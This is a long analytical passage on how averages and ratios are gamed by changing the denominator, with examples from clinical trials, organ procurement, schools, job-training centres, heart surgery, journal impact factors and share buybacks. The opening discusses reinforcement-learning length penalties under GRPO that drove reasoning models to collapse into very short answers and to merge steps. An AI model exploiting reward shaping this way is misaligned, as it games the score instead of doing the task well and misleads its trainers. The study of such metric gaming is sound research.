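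Also penalizing the length of wrong answers can be even riskier. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) combined a brevity bonus of weight 0.3 for correct answers with a length penalty on wrong ones, at weights of 0, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. Training collapsed at every weight above zero, and by step 800 at a weight of 0.01. Answers became very short and accuracy fell by at least 5 per cent from its peak.

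The training method, GRPO, probably explains why such a small penalty did so much damage. GRPO compares each answer's score with the scores of the model's other answers to the same question, and in its usual form divides the differences by their spread. When every answer to a hard question is wrong, the scores differ only because of the length penalty, and dividing by the spread gives a weight of 0.01 the same effect as one of 0.10. The division therefore changes the size of a charge that the designer set in advance.

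Some methods adjust the charge during training. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one that changes the penalty according to the model's current accuracy and another that switches it off if accuracy drops. These adjustments can prevent a collapse, but they make the charge depend on the optimizer's own success, as a ratio does.

### When the units have the wrong scores

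No charge can correct scores that put worthless units above valuable ones. In the earlier example, two reasoning steps score 0.9 each and a hard one scores 0.5. Adding padding steps that score 0.9 raises the total after charges unless the charge is at least 0.9. Leaving out the hard step raises it whenever the charge is above 0.5. Every charge therefore rewards at least one of these changes, and a charge of 0.8 rewards both.

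Charging by the step also encourages the model to merge steps, as Cheng and colleagues' model did. Charging by the token would remove that incentive, because merging two steps barely changes the number of tokens.

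## The case for fixing in advance who or what is counted

A fixed charge turns the average into a kind of total. Another option is to keep the average but prevent the optimizer from changing the denominator, either by fixing it before the optimizer acts or by having someone else count. The argument for this is that people often want to know an average, such as how well a hospital's patients do, and it goes wrong only when the hospital can choose who counts as a patient.

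One way to fix the count is to use a cohort, a list of individuals drawn up at the start whose results count whether or not they stay. Later arrivals are left out. An outside count comes from someone the optimizer can't influence, such as a census office. A constant divisor stays the same whatever happens to the group. A floor lets the denominator rise but stops it falling below a set number.

The table applies each form to the four people with welfare 9, 8, 7 and 4, whose average is 7. Anyone who leaves scores zero. The constant divisor and the floor are both 4.

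| Denominator | Person at 4 leaves | Person at 6 joins |
|---|---|---|
| Current members | 8 | 6.8 |
| Cohort fixed at the start | 6 | 7 |
| Outside count | 8 | 6.8 |
| Constant divisor | 6 | 8.5 |
| Floor | 6 | 6.8 |

When people are actually removed or added, the outside count gives the same results as the ordinary average, because the counter correctly reports that three people remain or that there are now five. It protects only against false reports. If the optimizer dropped the person at 4 from its own records while they were still there, the outside count would still include them, and the score would be 24/4, or 6.

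A constant divisor, which some methods of training language models use, ranks outcomes as the total does, since dividing everything by the same number doesn't change the order. Adding anyone with a value above zero therefore raises the score, and the total's problems with padding and the repugnant conclusion remain. A floor on the divisor keeps the average's penalty for adding below-average members, and it protects existing members only when the group is small. If the group had grown to ten, an optimizer could remove six people before a floor of four made any difference.

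### Patients who drop out of a trial

Clinical trials use a cohort fixed at the start. Suppose researchers assign a drug to 100 patients, 30 drop out, and 56 of the remaining 70 recover. The recovery rate is 80 per cent among those who stayed but 56 per cent among all those assigned the drug. Intention-to-treat analysis divides by 100 because it counts every patient in their assigned group, whether or not they took the treatment.

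Now suppose the researchers gave another 100 patients a placebo, all of them stayed, and 60 recovered. Among patients who stayed, the recovery rate was 80% on the drug and 60% on the placebo. Among all those assigned, it was 56% on the drug and 60% on the placebo. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but patients who feel worse or suffer side effects are more likely to leave, so the 70 who stayed on the drug may have been more likely to recover even without it.

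Researchers should keep following patients who stop taking the drug. When they can't, they have to assume how many of them recovered. The 56 per cent figure assumes that none of the 30 who stopped did. If all 30 recovered, the rate would be 86 per cent. The placebo's rate of 60 per cent lies between these limits, so this trial can't show which treatment is better, although the 80 per cent figure suggests that it can.

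Intention-to-treat analysis estimates the effect of assigning a treatment, including the effect of some people not taking it. A health service deciding whether to offer a drug needs this estimate, but a patient who is sure to take the drug wants to know the effect of taking it. If the drug raises the chance of recovery by 20 points among people who take it, and 70 per cent of those assigned do so, the estimate is 14 points. Dividing 14 by 0.7 recovers the 20, provided that assignment has no effect on people who don't take the drug and nobody in the other group gets it. This dilution is especially dangerous in trials meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, because patients who stop taking either drug make the two look alike.

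Fixing the list at assignment also leaves the company free to choose whom to enrol. For example, it can give every candidate the drug for a few weeks before assignment and exclude those who react badly. The comparison within the trial is still fair, but the results may not apply to the people excluded.

### Lists that go out of date

Fixing the list of patients in advance is harder to sustain for a clinic than for a trial, because a clinic continues indefinitely. If a clinic's score covers only patients registered on 1 January, treating someone who registers on 2 January does not improve the score. After ten years, many of the original patients will have moved or died, and the score will measure little of the clinic's current work.

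The usual remedy is a rolling cohort. The clinic could start a new list every three months and follow the people on each list for a year. A newcomer would wait at most three months to be counted, and would be counted for the full year even if they left. But staff could still delay registering a difficult patient, or refuse to register them at all. Counting everyone who lives in the area would prevent this, because the clinic can't choose who lives there. American regulators made a similar change to how they measure organ donation.

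### Counting potential organ donors

In the United States, each organ procurement organisation recovers organs from people who have died in its own area. *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Organ Procurement Organizations Conditions for Coverage* (2020), a federal rule, replaced the measures that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that certifies these organisations, used to judge them. At the time there were 58 organisations, and 108,725 people were waiting for an organ.

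Under the old rules, an organisation had to reach a minimum on two of three measures, which a CMS press release (2020) lists as the donation rate of eligible donors, the observed donation rate and the number of organs per donor. The organisations reported the eligible deaths themselves, according to SRTR, the national transplant registry. If 100 eligible people died and 60 became donors, an organisation could raise its rate from 60 to 75 per cent without recovering another organ by leaving out 20 of the deaths that led to no donation. Even an honest count missed some potential donors, such as people over 75.

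Measuring organs per donor created a different incentive. An organisation that recovers an average of 3.5 organs from 100 donors lowers that average by recovering a single kidney from one more. CMS quotes critics who said that this measure led organisations to overlook older donors with only one organ to give. CMS itself complained that the old measures weren't objective or transparent enough. That is a good reason to replace them, but it doesn't show that any organisation hid deaths.

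CMS (2020) defines the new donation rate as the number of donors divided by the number of hospital deaths at age 75 or under from causes consistent with donation. CMS takes the deaths from national death records, so an organisation can't lower the count by reporting fewer deaths. The extra kidney now raises the score, because it adds a donor and leaves the number of deaths unchanged.

Hospital referrals of possible donors would be a worse denominator. In *Organ retrieval and collection of health information for donation*, a paper on data from six organisations, Adam, Pollard and colleagues (2026) explain that hospitals don't refer every eligible death and that the number they miss varies widely. Each organisation also agrees with its hospitals on the clinical signs that should trigger a referral. The six organisations received 133,101 referrals between 2015 and 2021, and 8,972 of them (6.7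 per cent) led to donation. If stricter criteria had excluded 33,101 of the patients who never became donors, the rate would have been 9 per cent with the same donors.

The main objection to death records is that they include many people who could never have donated. A donor has to be on a ventilator, and OPTN (2021), the national transplant network, objected that death records don't show who was. AOPO (2020), the organisations' trade body, said that 30 to 60 per cent of death certificates give the wrong cause of death, and asked CMS to count only patients who died in hospital on a ventilator. Adam and colleagues report internal estimates from the organisations that only 30 to 40 per cent of the people counted are viable candidates. Adam and colleagues still defend the count as consistent, because it relies on public data, not the organisations' own figures.

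The overcount can distort the ranking only if the viable share of deaths differs between areas, because otherwise it lowers every score by the same proportion. Suppose two areas each have 1,000 counted deaths, of which 400 are viable in one and 300 in the other. If both organisations turn half of their viable candidates into donors, they score 20 and 15 per cent despite doing equally well. *Population Characteristics and Organ Procurement Organization Performance Metrics* (Lopez, Mohan and Schold, 2023) found that adjusting for how deprived each area was would have moved between 15.5 and 27.6 per cent of organisations (9 to 16 of the 58) to a different performance tier, depending on the year. This is a good argument for adjusting the outside count, but not for returning it to the organisations. AOPO's own alternative donation rate also uses death records, with different criteria for age and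 medical conditions.

The new rule also left a loophole in the numerator. It counts a pancreas recovered for research as a transplanted organ, and a person who gives only a pancreas for research as a donor. *Procurement of Pancreatic Tissue for Research From Deceased Donors* (Goldberg, Lahrman and Wadsworth, 2023) compared the 27 months before the change with the 27 months after it. The number of pancreases recovered for research rose from 1,258 to 4,563, or from 4.6 to 14.0 per 100 donors. The rate had been stable before the rule, apart from a dip early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and began to rise in the first quarter of 2021.

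Goldberg and colleagues also point out that organisations in the lower two of CMS's three tiers were overrepresented among those with the biggest increases, making up 12 of the 14 with a significant jump after the rule. But those tiers contained 41 of all 56 organisations, so the timing of the increases is stronger evidence. The researchers couldn't tell what the pancreases were used for, and some may have gone to valuable research. They recommend leaving research organs out of the performance scores.

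It is harder to tell whether the rule increased donation. In the same study, the number of donors rose by 20 per cent, from 27,144 to 32,588. But the earlier period included the start of the pandemic, and SRTR data show that transplants from dead donors had been increasing since 2012. CMS (2026) credits its reforms with doubling the number of high-performing organisations and cutting the number of underperformers by more than half. This is consistent with the tier counts, since 15 organisations were in the top tier and 23 in the bottom one in 2023, whereas AOPO expected as many as 10 in the bottom tier and another 16 in the middle in 2026. Research pancreases could account for part of the improvement.

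The new measures count towards recertification for the first time in 2026. Organisations in the bottom tier risk losing their certification, and those in the middle may have to compete to keep their areas. A CMS timetable (2026) projected a further rule late in the year, with decisions on both tiers after it took effect. Current agreements expire in January 2027, though CMS can extend them. Organisations have challenged the 2020 rule in court. *New England Donor Services, Inc. v. United States Department of Health* (Henderson and Hayes, 2026) describes a case in Washington that was still undecided in June. In October, Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'* reported that a Florida judge had let the federal rule for removing poor performers go ahead.

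A donation rate also leaves out how safely an organisation treats patients. In August 2026 the government moved to decertify Network for Hope, which covers Kentucky and parts of neighbouring states, over patient safety failures (Mukherjee, 2026, *HHS moves to decertify organ procurement group over patient safety failures*). Safety needs its own check because a donation rate won't measure it, whichever denominator is used.

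### Counting people who will exist anyway

Person-affecting views are the ethical counterpart of a fixed cohort. They start from the idea that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, so creating a happy person is not an improvement in itself. Greaves quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

Presentism counts only people who exist now, while necessitarianism counts only those who will exist under every option. Both views count the same people whichever option is chosen, so ranking options by average gives the same result as ranking them by total. Killing someone doesn't remove them from the count, and having a child who will be less happy than average doesn't lower the average.

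The simplest objection is that people who aren't on the list also matter. Greaves imagines two futures with equally many people, all born later, who live in bliss in one and in hell in the other. Presentists must call these futures equally good. Necessitarians have a similar problem if a couple could have a child who would suffer terribly, because they don't count the suffering of someone whose existence depends on the choice. Many people attracted to neutrality therefore apply it only to lives worth living, and hold that adding a life of suffering makes things worse.

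Under necessitarianism, adding an option can also reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose a parent can have a child and keep a welfare of 10 while the child has 1, or make a small sacrifice so that the parent has 9 and the child has 50. If these are the only options, the child exists either way, and the sacrifice is clearly better. If the parent could also have no child, the child no longer counts, so necessitarians compare only the parent's 10 and 9, and the sacrifice becomes worse.

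Parfit's non-identity problem arises because many choices affect who is born. Suppose one energy policy leads to a million people living at welfare level 80 a century from now, and another leads to a million different people living at level 30. Nobody in the second future is worse off, because under the first policy they would never have existed. Necessitarians count only people who would exist under both policies, so they count none of these two million and rank the policies equally. Average and total utilitarians prefer the first policy because its people have higher welfare. A constant divisor also gives the right answer here, because it fixes only a number, not which people are counted.

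Some philosophers reply by measuring harm, which they define as the gap between a person's welfare and the best welfare that person could have had. They prefer the outcome with the smallest total harm. The simple version doesn't help, because none of the two million people could have had a better life under the other policy. Greaves describes a version by Christopher Meacham that pairs people across outcomes. If each person at 30 has a counterpart at 80, each person at 30 suffers a harm of 50, and the first policy is better on this measure.

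But minimising harm can give parents a reason not to have a child, even one who would have an excellent life. If a child lives at a welfare level of 90 but could have lived at 100, the child suffers a harm of 10, while having no child causes no harm.

### Keeping the dead in the average

Another way to remove the incentive to kill is to leave the dead in the denominator. In a discussion of average utilitarianism on an online forum, one participant suggested giving everyone who has died a welfare of zero. Killing the person at 4 would then lower the average, as it does with a fixed cohort. The participant noted that average utilitarians still wouldn't want to create someone with below-average welfare, but they wouldn't want to kill that person afterwards either.

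More generally, if each dead person counts as having welfare d and N includes both the living and the dead, the death of someone with welfare w changes the average by (d − w)/N. Killing raises the average only if w is below d, so d works like a critical level for deaths. But everyone dies eventually, and if d is zero, the dead pull the average down. If the original four have a total welfare of 28 and 96 other people have already died, the average is 28/100, or 0.28, and adding someone at 1 raises it. As the dead accumulate, the welfare a new person needs to raise the average falls towards zero, so this proposal comes to treat births much as total utilitarianism does.

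Another participant objected that scoring the dead at zero treats someone who was tortured to death the same as someone who died happy, and proposed counting the dead at their lifetime welfare instead. This is Hurka's whole-life average, and it brings back his problem with births.

Counting every past life also makes the denominator so large that any present action barely changes the average. This doesn't affect how options compare if they share a denominator, but a harm counts for less if it happens after the denominator has grown. Suppose a tribe has had 100 members so far, and someone can prevent either one blow today or three equally painful blows in a century, when the tribe will have had 400. If each blow costs 1 unit of welfare, the blow today lowers the average by 0.01 and the three later blows together lower it by only 0.0075, so the rule favours preventing the single blow. Averaging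 over everyone who will ever live solves this by giving all four blows the same denominator, but if infinitely many people will live, there is no finite number to divide by.

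## Whether institutions and companies really change the denominator

The choice between these rules matters more if people often change a denominator when they can, and if they change it by a lot. Economists have studied this in schools, job-training centres, hospitals and companies. The editors of a medical journal have also described how their journal's score depended on which articles a company chose to count.

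Denominators also change for innocent reasons. A school may suspend a pupil for fighting, and a surgeon may turn away a patient who would probably die during the operation. A smaller denominator alone is not evidence of manipulation, so the more convincing studies look for changes that occur only when and where they would improve a score.

### Suspensions around test dates

A school's average test score excludes pupils who are suspended on test day. If 200 pupils would average 300 points, and two of them would score 200 each, the average without those two is about 301.

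In a May 2006 paper, the economist David Figlio tested whether Florida schools used suspensions in this way. Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006) describes his data, which covered 41,803 incidents at 504 schools over four years. In each incident the school suspended two pupils, and in 60 per cent of incidents one pupil got a longer suspension than the other. Comparing pupils from the same incident removes much of the variation in how serious the offences were, although one pupil may still have behaved worse.

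Pupils with lower past scores received 2.35 days of suspension on average, and pupils with higher ones received 1.91. Schools punished weak pupils more harshly all year, but the gap grew substantially around the test dates, and only in the grades whose results counted. Behaviour would explain this only if weak pupils misbehaved more seriously in the testing season, and only in certain grades. In the University of Florida press release *Schools suspend poor students to raise test scores, study shows* (2006), Figlio added that a long suspension can also cover the make-up dates, so that the pupil never takes the test.

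The effect on scores was probably small. Jay Greene, an education researcher who had studied the same Florida tests, told Education Week that the study was valid but the effects were relatively minimal. The suspensions may have mattered more to the pupils themselves, who lost days of school.

A spokeswoman for Florida's education department replied that excluding low scorers would no longer help, because since 2002 the state had rewarded improvement rather than overall performance. This is only partly reassuring. If improvement means this year's average minus last year's, excluding a low scorer still raises it. If it means each pupil's progress, the school gains by excluding the pupils who have progressed least.

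Other schools have removed pupils from the tested group for longer. Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* mentions studies from Texas and elsewhere in which schools raised their published scores by making weak pupils repeat the ninth grade, exempting them from the test as special-education pupils, or encouraging them to drop out. Motives are harder to establish in these cases, since a pupil with a learning disability may need special education regardless of its effect on the average.

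The same article reports that scores on tests with consequences for schools often rise dramatically, while scores on other tests of similar material rise only slightly or not at all. Changes in the denominator can't explain all of that gap, because teachers can also raise scores by drilling pupils in the format of one test.

### Deciding when a trainee has finished

In 1982 the US Congress set up a programme that trained poor people for work through more than 620 local centres. The Department of Labor judged each centre mainly by its employment rate, the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their case. A centre that beat its target for the year received a modest addition to its budget. But the centre chose when to close each case, so it could decide which year a trainee counted in, or wait for a day when the trainee had a job.

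Under an earlier programme, the department had seen some centres keep people on their books for two or three years after the last contact. It therefore required centres to close a case once a trainee had gone 90 days without training.

Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe how centres used those 90 days. If a trainee had a job when training ended, the centre typically closed the case at once. If the trainee found a job within 90 days, the centre closed the case as soon as the job began. It kept all other cases open until the last permitted day. No other timing would have produced a higher employment rate. If centres had reported every trainee on the day training ended, their rates would have been 20 per cent lower on average.

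Some of that 20 per cent reflects real success, because people often need a few weeks to find work. Better evidence of manipulation comes from the end of the financial year, when centres had to decide what to do with trainees who had finished but were still unemployed. Suppose three centres each have a target of 64 per cent and have closed 100 cases so far. Each also has ten such trainees, whose cases it can close now or leave until next year.

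| Trainees with jobs, out of 100 | Rate if the ten wait | Rate if the centre closes all ten now | Better choice for the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40% | 36% | Close them, since it will miss the target anyway |
| 66 | 66% | 60% | Wait |
| 85 | 85% | 77% | Close them, since it will beat the target anyway |

Real centres behaved like this, closing unemployed trainees' cases sooner when the centre was doing either very well or very badly against its targets. An innocent explanation is hard to find, because a trainee's need for more help doesn't depend on how close the centre is to its target.

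The manipulation also seems to have made the training less effective. Centres that did it most produced the smallest gains in earnings per trainee, perhaps because staff spent time tracking dates that they could have spent training people. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, conclude that it harmed the programme's true goal. This part of the evidence is less firm, since a badly run centre might both manipulate its figures and train people poorly.

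In 1990 the department switched to measuring jobs and earnings over the three months after a centre closed a case, which made the exact date matter less. Courty and Marschke surveyed managers about the change, and nine of the eleven who answered said their staff had begun to keep track of former trainees until the three months were over. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothes, or pressed employers to keep people on until then. Every manager said the centre offered no further placement or counselling after the third month. Some of this help may have led to lasting jobs, but its timing suggests that centres stopped it because the measurement period had ended.

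Until 1990 the department had also judged centres by their spending per trainee placed in a job, a ratio that improves as the denominator grows. Because budgets were fixed, a centre could improve its ratio only by placing more people. For example, a centre that spends $1 million and places 200 people spends $5,000 per placement. If it replaces long courses with help in finding any job quickly, and places 250, the figure falls to $4,000, whether or not the jobs last. Officials dropped the measure after they came to believe it was discouraging longer training.

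Centres could also influence the denominator at the start, by choosing whom to enrol. *Curbing Creamskimming*, by Courty, Kim and Marschke, studied incentives that made it more rewarding to serve particular groups of applicants. In response, caseworkers enrolled more people from those groups, including some with weaker prospects than they would otherwise have accepted, but they could still pick the most promising applicants within each group.

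### Turning away the sickest heart patients

In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate among patients who had coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania published similar reports from November 1992. These rates divide deaths by operations. Most bypass operations are elective, so a surgeon can influence the denominator by declining to operate. Suppose a surgeon expects 4 of 100 patients to die, and five of the 100 each have a 20 per cent chance of dying. Turning those five away leaves 3 expected deaths among 95 patients, so the rate falls from 4 to about 3.2 per cent although the surgeon is no more skilful.

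Both states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, which was meant to remove this incentive. But a surgeon who examines a patient learns things that the state's database doesn't record. For instance, the database may list two patients as diabetic when one has a far more severe case. Even if the adjustment were perfect on average, a few unexpected deaths could by chance put a surgeon at the bottom of a public ranking. In one survey, 63 per cent of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the reports.

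Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied what surgeons did, using records of elderly heart attack patients and elderly bypass patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania after publication with changes elsewhere. The heart attack patients are the most important part of the design because surgeons have little say over who belongs to this group. A heart attack is an emergency, and patients usually stay in the hospital that first admits them.

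After publication, bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those in other states. The severity of their illness, measured by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year, fell by between 2.4 and 5.3 per cent. The severity of heart attack patients' illness did not fall. Their chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13 per cent, but the whole increase went to people who hadn't been in hospital during the year before their heart attack.

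These healthier patients gained no measurable benefit from the extra operations, and sicker patients did worse. Among those who had been in hospital the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from 9.4 per cent, and repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points from 5.5 per cent. One version of the analysis also found a significant 0.8-point rise in deaths, but another did not.

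The one-year death rate among bypass patients fell by about 1 percentage point, similar to a fall that earlier researchers had attributed to better care. Among all heart attack patients, however, the death rate rose by about 0.45 points from 33 per cent, a change on the edge of statistical significance. If surgery had become safer, the wider group should have benefited too. The figures make more sense if surgeons were operating on people who were less likely to die.

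The evidence that the reports caused harm is somewhat stronger than the evidence for how they caused it. When Dranove and colleagues allowed for the possibility that New York and Pennsylvania were already on a different trend, the differences in treatment disappeared, but the differences in cost and health remained. Their data also cover at most the first four years of the reports. Over a longer period, less skilled surgeons might have stopped performing bypass surgery and others might have improved, and the researchers warn against interpreting their results too negatively.

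### Deciding what counts as an article

A journal's impact factor for 2005 was the number of citations that year to anything it had published in 2003 and 2004, divided by the number of "citable" articles it had published in those two years. Thomson Scientific, the company that calculated impact factors, decided which articles were citable. Medical journals print essays and other magazine pieces alongside research, and citations to those pieces counted in the numerator even when the company left the pieces out of the denominator.

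*The Impact Factor Game* (2006), an editorial in *PLoS Medicine*, describes the journal's discussions with the company before it received its first impact factor. Depending on which types of article the company counted, the impact factor could have been anywhere from less than 3 to 11. A hypothetical journal with 100 research articles, 300 other pieces and 1,100 citations would score 11 if the company counted only the research articles and 2.75 if it counted everything.

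The company at first counted nearly all the magazine pieces, which the editors argued was unfair compared with how it treated other medical journals. The impact factor was eventually set at 8.4, and *New impact factors for PLoS journals* (2007) reports that it was 13.8 a year later. Choosing the lowest count instead of the highest would therefore have raised the impact factor by more than this increase, which readers would probably have taken for a great improvement in the journal.

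According to the *PLoS Medicine* editors, it is well known that many journals try to influence this count. An editor can publish fewer research articles, or can cut references or remove abstracts from minor articles so that they look too insubstantial to be citable. The editors said they hadn't done this themselves, and gave no figures for how many journals do. Their account comes from one side of a negotiation, so it is good evidence of how far the count can move the score but weak evidence of how often editors try to influence it.

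There is a fair argument for leaving some items out of the denominator. Garfield (2006), who was chairman emeritus of Thomson Scientific, points out that the leading medical journals publish many items that aren't substantive as far as citations are concerned. Counting them would penalise a journal for printing letters. But a consistent rule would also leave citations to those items out of the numerator.

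### Buying back shares

Earnings per share are a company's profit divided by the number of its shares, and the company can reduce that number by buying some of the shares back. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $20 each and makes $100 a year, or $1 a share. It holds $200 in cash, which earns 2 per cent a year after tax. If it spends the cash on ten of its own shares, it gives up $4 of interest and makes $96 on 90 shares, or about $1.07 a share, a rise of nearly 7 per cent. No shareholder is richer, because the company was worth $2,000 and has paid out $200, so each of the remaining 90 shares is still worth $20.

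The rise follows from the marginal rule. Each share bought back costs the company 40 cents a year in lost interest, less than the average earnings of $1 a share, so removing it raises the average. If the cash had been earning 6 per cent, each share would have cost $1.20 a year and the buyback would have lowered earnings per share to about 98 cents.

Managers have a reason to care about very small changes in earnings per share, because stock analysts publish forecasts of it and investors notice whether a company meets them. *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases* (Almeida, Fos and Kronlund, 2015) gives the example of a company with a billion shares at $60 each that is about to report $2.99 when analysts expect $3.00. It can report $3.01 instead by spending $600 million to buy back ten million shares. This is expensive for a gain of two cents, because it uses cash equal to 1 per cent of the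 value of the company's shares, more than four times what companies in the paper's data spent in an average quarter. But share prices rose about as much for companies that beat the forecast with the help of a buyback as for those that beat it without one.

Almeida and colleagues used quarterly results of American companies from 1988 to 2010. They calculated what each company's earnings per share would have been without any buyback, then compared companies that would have narrowly missed the forecast with those that would have narrowly beaten it. A cent either way should make little difference to a company's prospects, so the two groups ought to be otherwise alike. Fewer than 1.5 per cent of companies just above the forecast made a buyback large enough to add a cent to earnings per share, compared with about 3.5 per cent of those just below. On these figures, roughly two in every hundred companies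 that were about to narrowly miss the forecast bought back shares for that reason.

The companies seem to have paid for the buybacks partly by cutting jobs and investment. Over the next four quarters, companies that had bought back shares to meet a forecast made larger cuts than those that hadn't needed buybacks to meet theirs. The difference was equivalent to about 10 per cent of average capital spending, 5 per cent of average employment and 3 per cent of average spending on research and development. The pattern was weak or absent among companies whose annual statements to shareholders didn't mention earnings per share, and among those too short of money for large buybacks. This supports the view that the buybacks led to the cuts, because a hidden difference between narrow misses and narrow beats should have affected those companies too.

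Cutting jobs and investment might be good for a company that had too much of both. Almeida and colleagues found that these buybacks did no harm, on average, to shareholder value or later performance. But *Do Short-Term Incentives Affect Long-Term Productivity?*, a follow-up by Almeida, Ersahin and colleagues using census data, found that companies made cuts at productive and unproductive plants alike. A company using the buyback to get rid of waste would have started with its least productive plants.

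Paul Griffin and David Lont dispute whether companies use buybacks to meet forecasts at all. In *Share Buybacks and Earnings Management*, they examined 154,090 quarterly results from 2004 to 2019, a period for which companies had to disclose their actual buybacks. Earlier researchers had often relied on estimates. Among buybacks that raised earnings per share, the average gain was a fifth of a cent, and fewer than 15 per cent added a cent or more. Only a small part of those came when the extra cent could have turned a missed forecast into a beaten one.

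A small average gain is compatible with the earlier findings, which concern a few companies very close to their forecasts. Griffin and Lont's objection to the method is more serious. Actual results tend to cluster at or just above the forecast. If a company exactly meets its forecast and has bought back shares for some unrelated reason, adding one cent to earnings per share, subtracting that cent puts it among the companies that "would have missed". Companies with buybacks would then cluster just below the forecast even if no manager had looked at it. Griffin and Lont also found that this clustering was greater for buybacks that don't raise earnings per share and so can't help a company meet its forecast.

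The arithmetic alone can't easily explain why the pattern was weak among companies that didn't mention earnings per share, since subtracting the gain would misplace them in the same way. Some managers probably did use buybacks to meet forecasts before 2010, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and the newer data show little sign that the practice is widespread.

### Shrinking a business to raise its return

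The same incentive exists inside companies that pay managers for return on investment. Suppose a division makes 12 a year on assets of 100, and its manager gets a bonus if the return reaches 15 per cent. The manager could raise profit by a quarter, to 15, or sell a third of the assets, choosing those that return only 6 per cent. The sale would reduce profit to 10 and assets to about 67, which is also a return of 15 per cent.

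The management writers Gary Hamel and C. K. Prahalad call this "denominator management". According to Arthur D. Little's *Managing Innovation*, their book *Competing for the Future* treats a company's value as a fraction, with revenues and profits over investment and costs. In a passage from *Harvard Business Review*, they complain that executives soon find it easier to cut investment and staff than to increase revenues. They add that such managers react too quickly to a downturn, then take a long time to regain the lost skills when business recovers.

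Prahalad and Hamel say that many companies improve a ratio by changing its denominator, but they don't measure how many. The best support for their claim is Balachandran's finding that companies invested more after switching from return on investment to residual income, though some may have been planning to expand anyway.

A manager who sells assets may also be doing what the owners want. If capital costs 10 per cent, assets that return 6 per cent don't cover that cost, so selling them is right even though profit falls. An outsider who sees only a smaller division with a higher return can't tell whether the manager sold assets like these or ones worth keeping.

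### When a published ratio improves the work

Some people respond to a ratio by getting better at their jobs. Researchers who studied New York's surgery reports found that poorly rated hospitals changed how they cared for patients, and that highly rated hospitals and surgeons gained a larger share of patients. Dranove and colleagues dispute how much of the fall in deaths these changes explain, but they too found a benefit. After New York and Pennsylvania published their reports, heart attack patients at teaching hospitals became sicker on average, while those at other hospitals did not. Teaching hospitals probably offered better care, so more of the patients who needed that care were getting it.

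Limited evidence from two other states suggests that a different denominator would have done less harm. California and Wisconsin reported deaths among everyone with a particular illness, whether or not they had an operation, so a surgeon couldn't improve the figure by declining to operate. Dranove and colleagues found no robust sign of selection there, and heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to states without reports. The comparison is rough because these reports used less detailed records and California's began only in 1994, the last year of the data.

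Job placement is another favourable case. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied providers whose contracts gradually moved from paying partly for results to paying only for results. The providers chose easier clients and manipulated their figures in other ways, but this had little effect on the programme's outcomes. Full payment by results appeared to increase placements among people who were fairly easy to employ, though the jobs didn't last any longer. Whether this was a success depends on whether the government wanted more people in work for a while or in lasting careers.

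Smaller denominators can also be harmless, or even desirable. A surgeon who stops operating on people too frail to benefit lowers both the number of operations and the death rate, and the patients are better off. The worse outcomes among sicker patients in New York and Pennsylvania are evidence against that explanation there. A company that has more cash than good projects should probably return some of it to shareholders, which may raise its earnings per share. Almeida and colleagues cite earlier research in which share prices rose more after buyback announcements by cash-rich companies.

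### What would settle the size of the problem

In all these cases, the people who stood to gain either controlled the denominator or could lobby whoever did. Teachers, caseworkers and surgeons also knew more about each pupil, trainee or patient than the officials who designed the measure. The clearest evidence of manipulation comes from close to a threshold, such as a test date, an annual target or an analyst's forecast, perhaps partly because a threshold gives researchers something to compare. A school that quietly discourages weak pupils from enrolling all year round would be much harder to catch, so these studies could miss much of the manipulation.

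The size of the change in a score is a poor guide to the damage. Choosing which articles count as citable could nearly quadruple a journal's impact factor without changing the articles themselves. The shift towards healthier bypass patients was only a few per cent, but it probably left some of the sickest patients with more heart failure. Even a complete total of the score changes would therefore not measure the harm from manipulation.

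A better estimate would start with a list kept by someone other than the organisation being scored, such as a list of every pupil enrolled in the autumn or every patient admitted with a heart attack. Researchers could then compare the published score with the score for everyone on the list, and follow up the people missing from the published score. This was possible for the heart attack patients, and national death records now make it possible for organ donation. The comparison and follow-up show how much the denominator has changed and what happened to the people no longer in it, but not why they left.

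To separate manipulation from innocent change, Courty and Marschke propose in *A General Test of Gaming* comparing how closely a measure correlates with an organisation's true goal before and after the measure is rewarded. Before employment rates are rewarded, the training centres with the highest rates might also be the ones that raise their trainees' earnings most. Once the rate brings in money, centres that are good at timing move up whether or not they train people well, and the correlation weakens. Courty and Marschke found evidence of this weakening in a public organisation. But the correlation can also weaken without manipulation, if weak centres catch up and the differences between centres shrink.

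It also requires measuring the true goal, which is often the most expensive part. A randomised trial of the federal training programme, which compared people offered training with similar people who had to wait, covered only 16 of the 620 centres. It took seven years and by one estimate cost more than $21 million. Finer data would help with buybacks, since a purchase in the last days of a quarter, when managers know roughly what they will report, is more suspicious than one at the beginning. A 2023 American rule would have made companies file daily figures, but Griffin and Lont note that a federal appeals court found it arbitrary that October and sent it back to the regulator.

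Most of these studies also examined places where someone already suspected manipulation, so they can't show how common it is among all organisations that use ratios. To find that out, researchers would have to pick measures at random and check each one more than once. The training centres changed their behaviour whenever the Department of Labor changed its rules, so a single check in the 1980s would have missed what they did after 1990.

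## Whether systems that serve the average user drive users away

The surgeons, schools and companies in the last section chose whom or what to leave out, but a service's worst-served users can also leave on their own. Suppose a speech recogniser has 900 users for whom it gets 5 per cent of words wrong, and 100 users with an unfamiliar accent for whom it gets 40 per cent wrong. The average error rate is 8.5 per cent. If 80 of the second group stop using it, the average falls to 5.8 per cent, although the recogniser works no better for anyone. By the marginal rule, the average falls whenever a user with an above-average error rate leaves.

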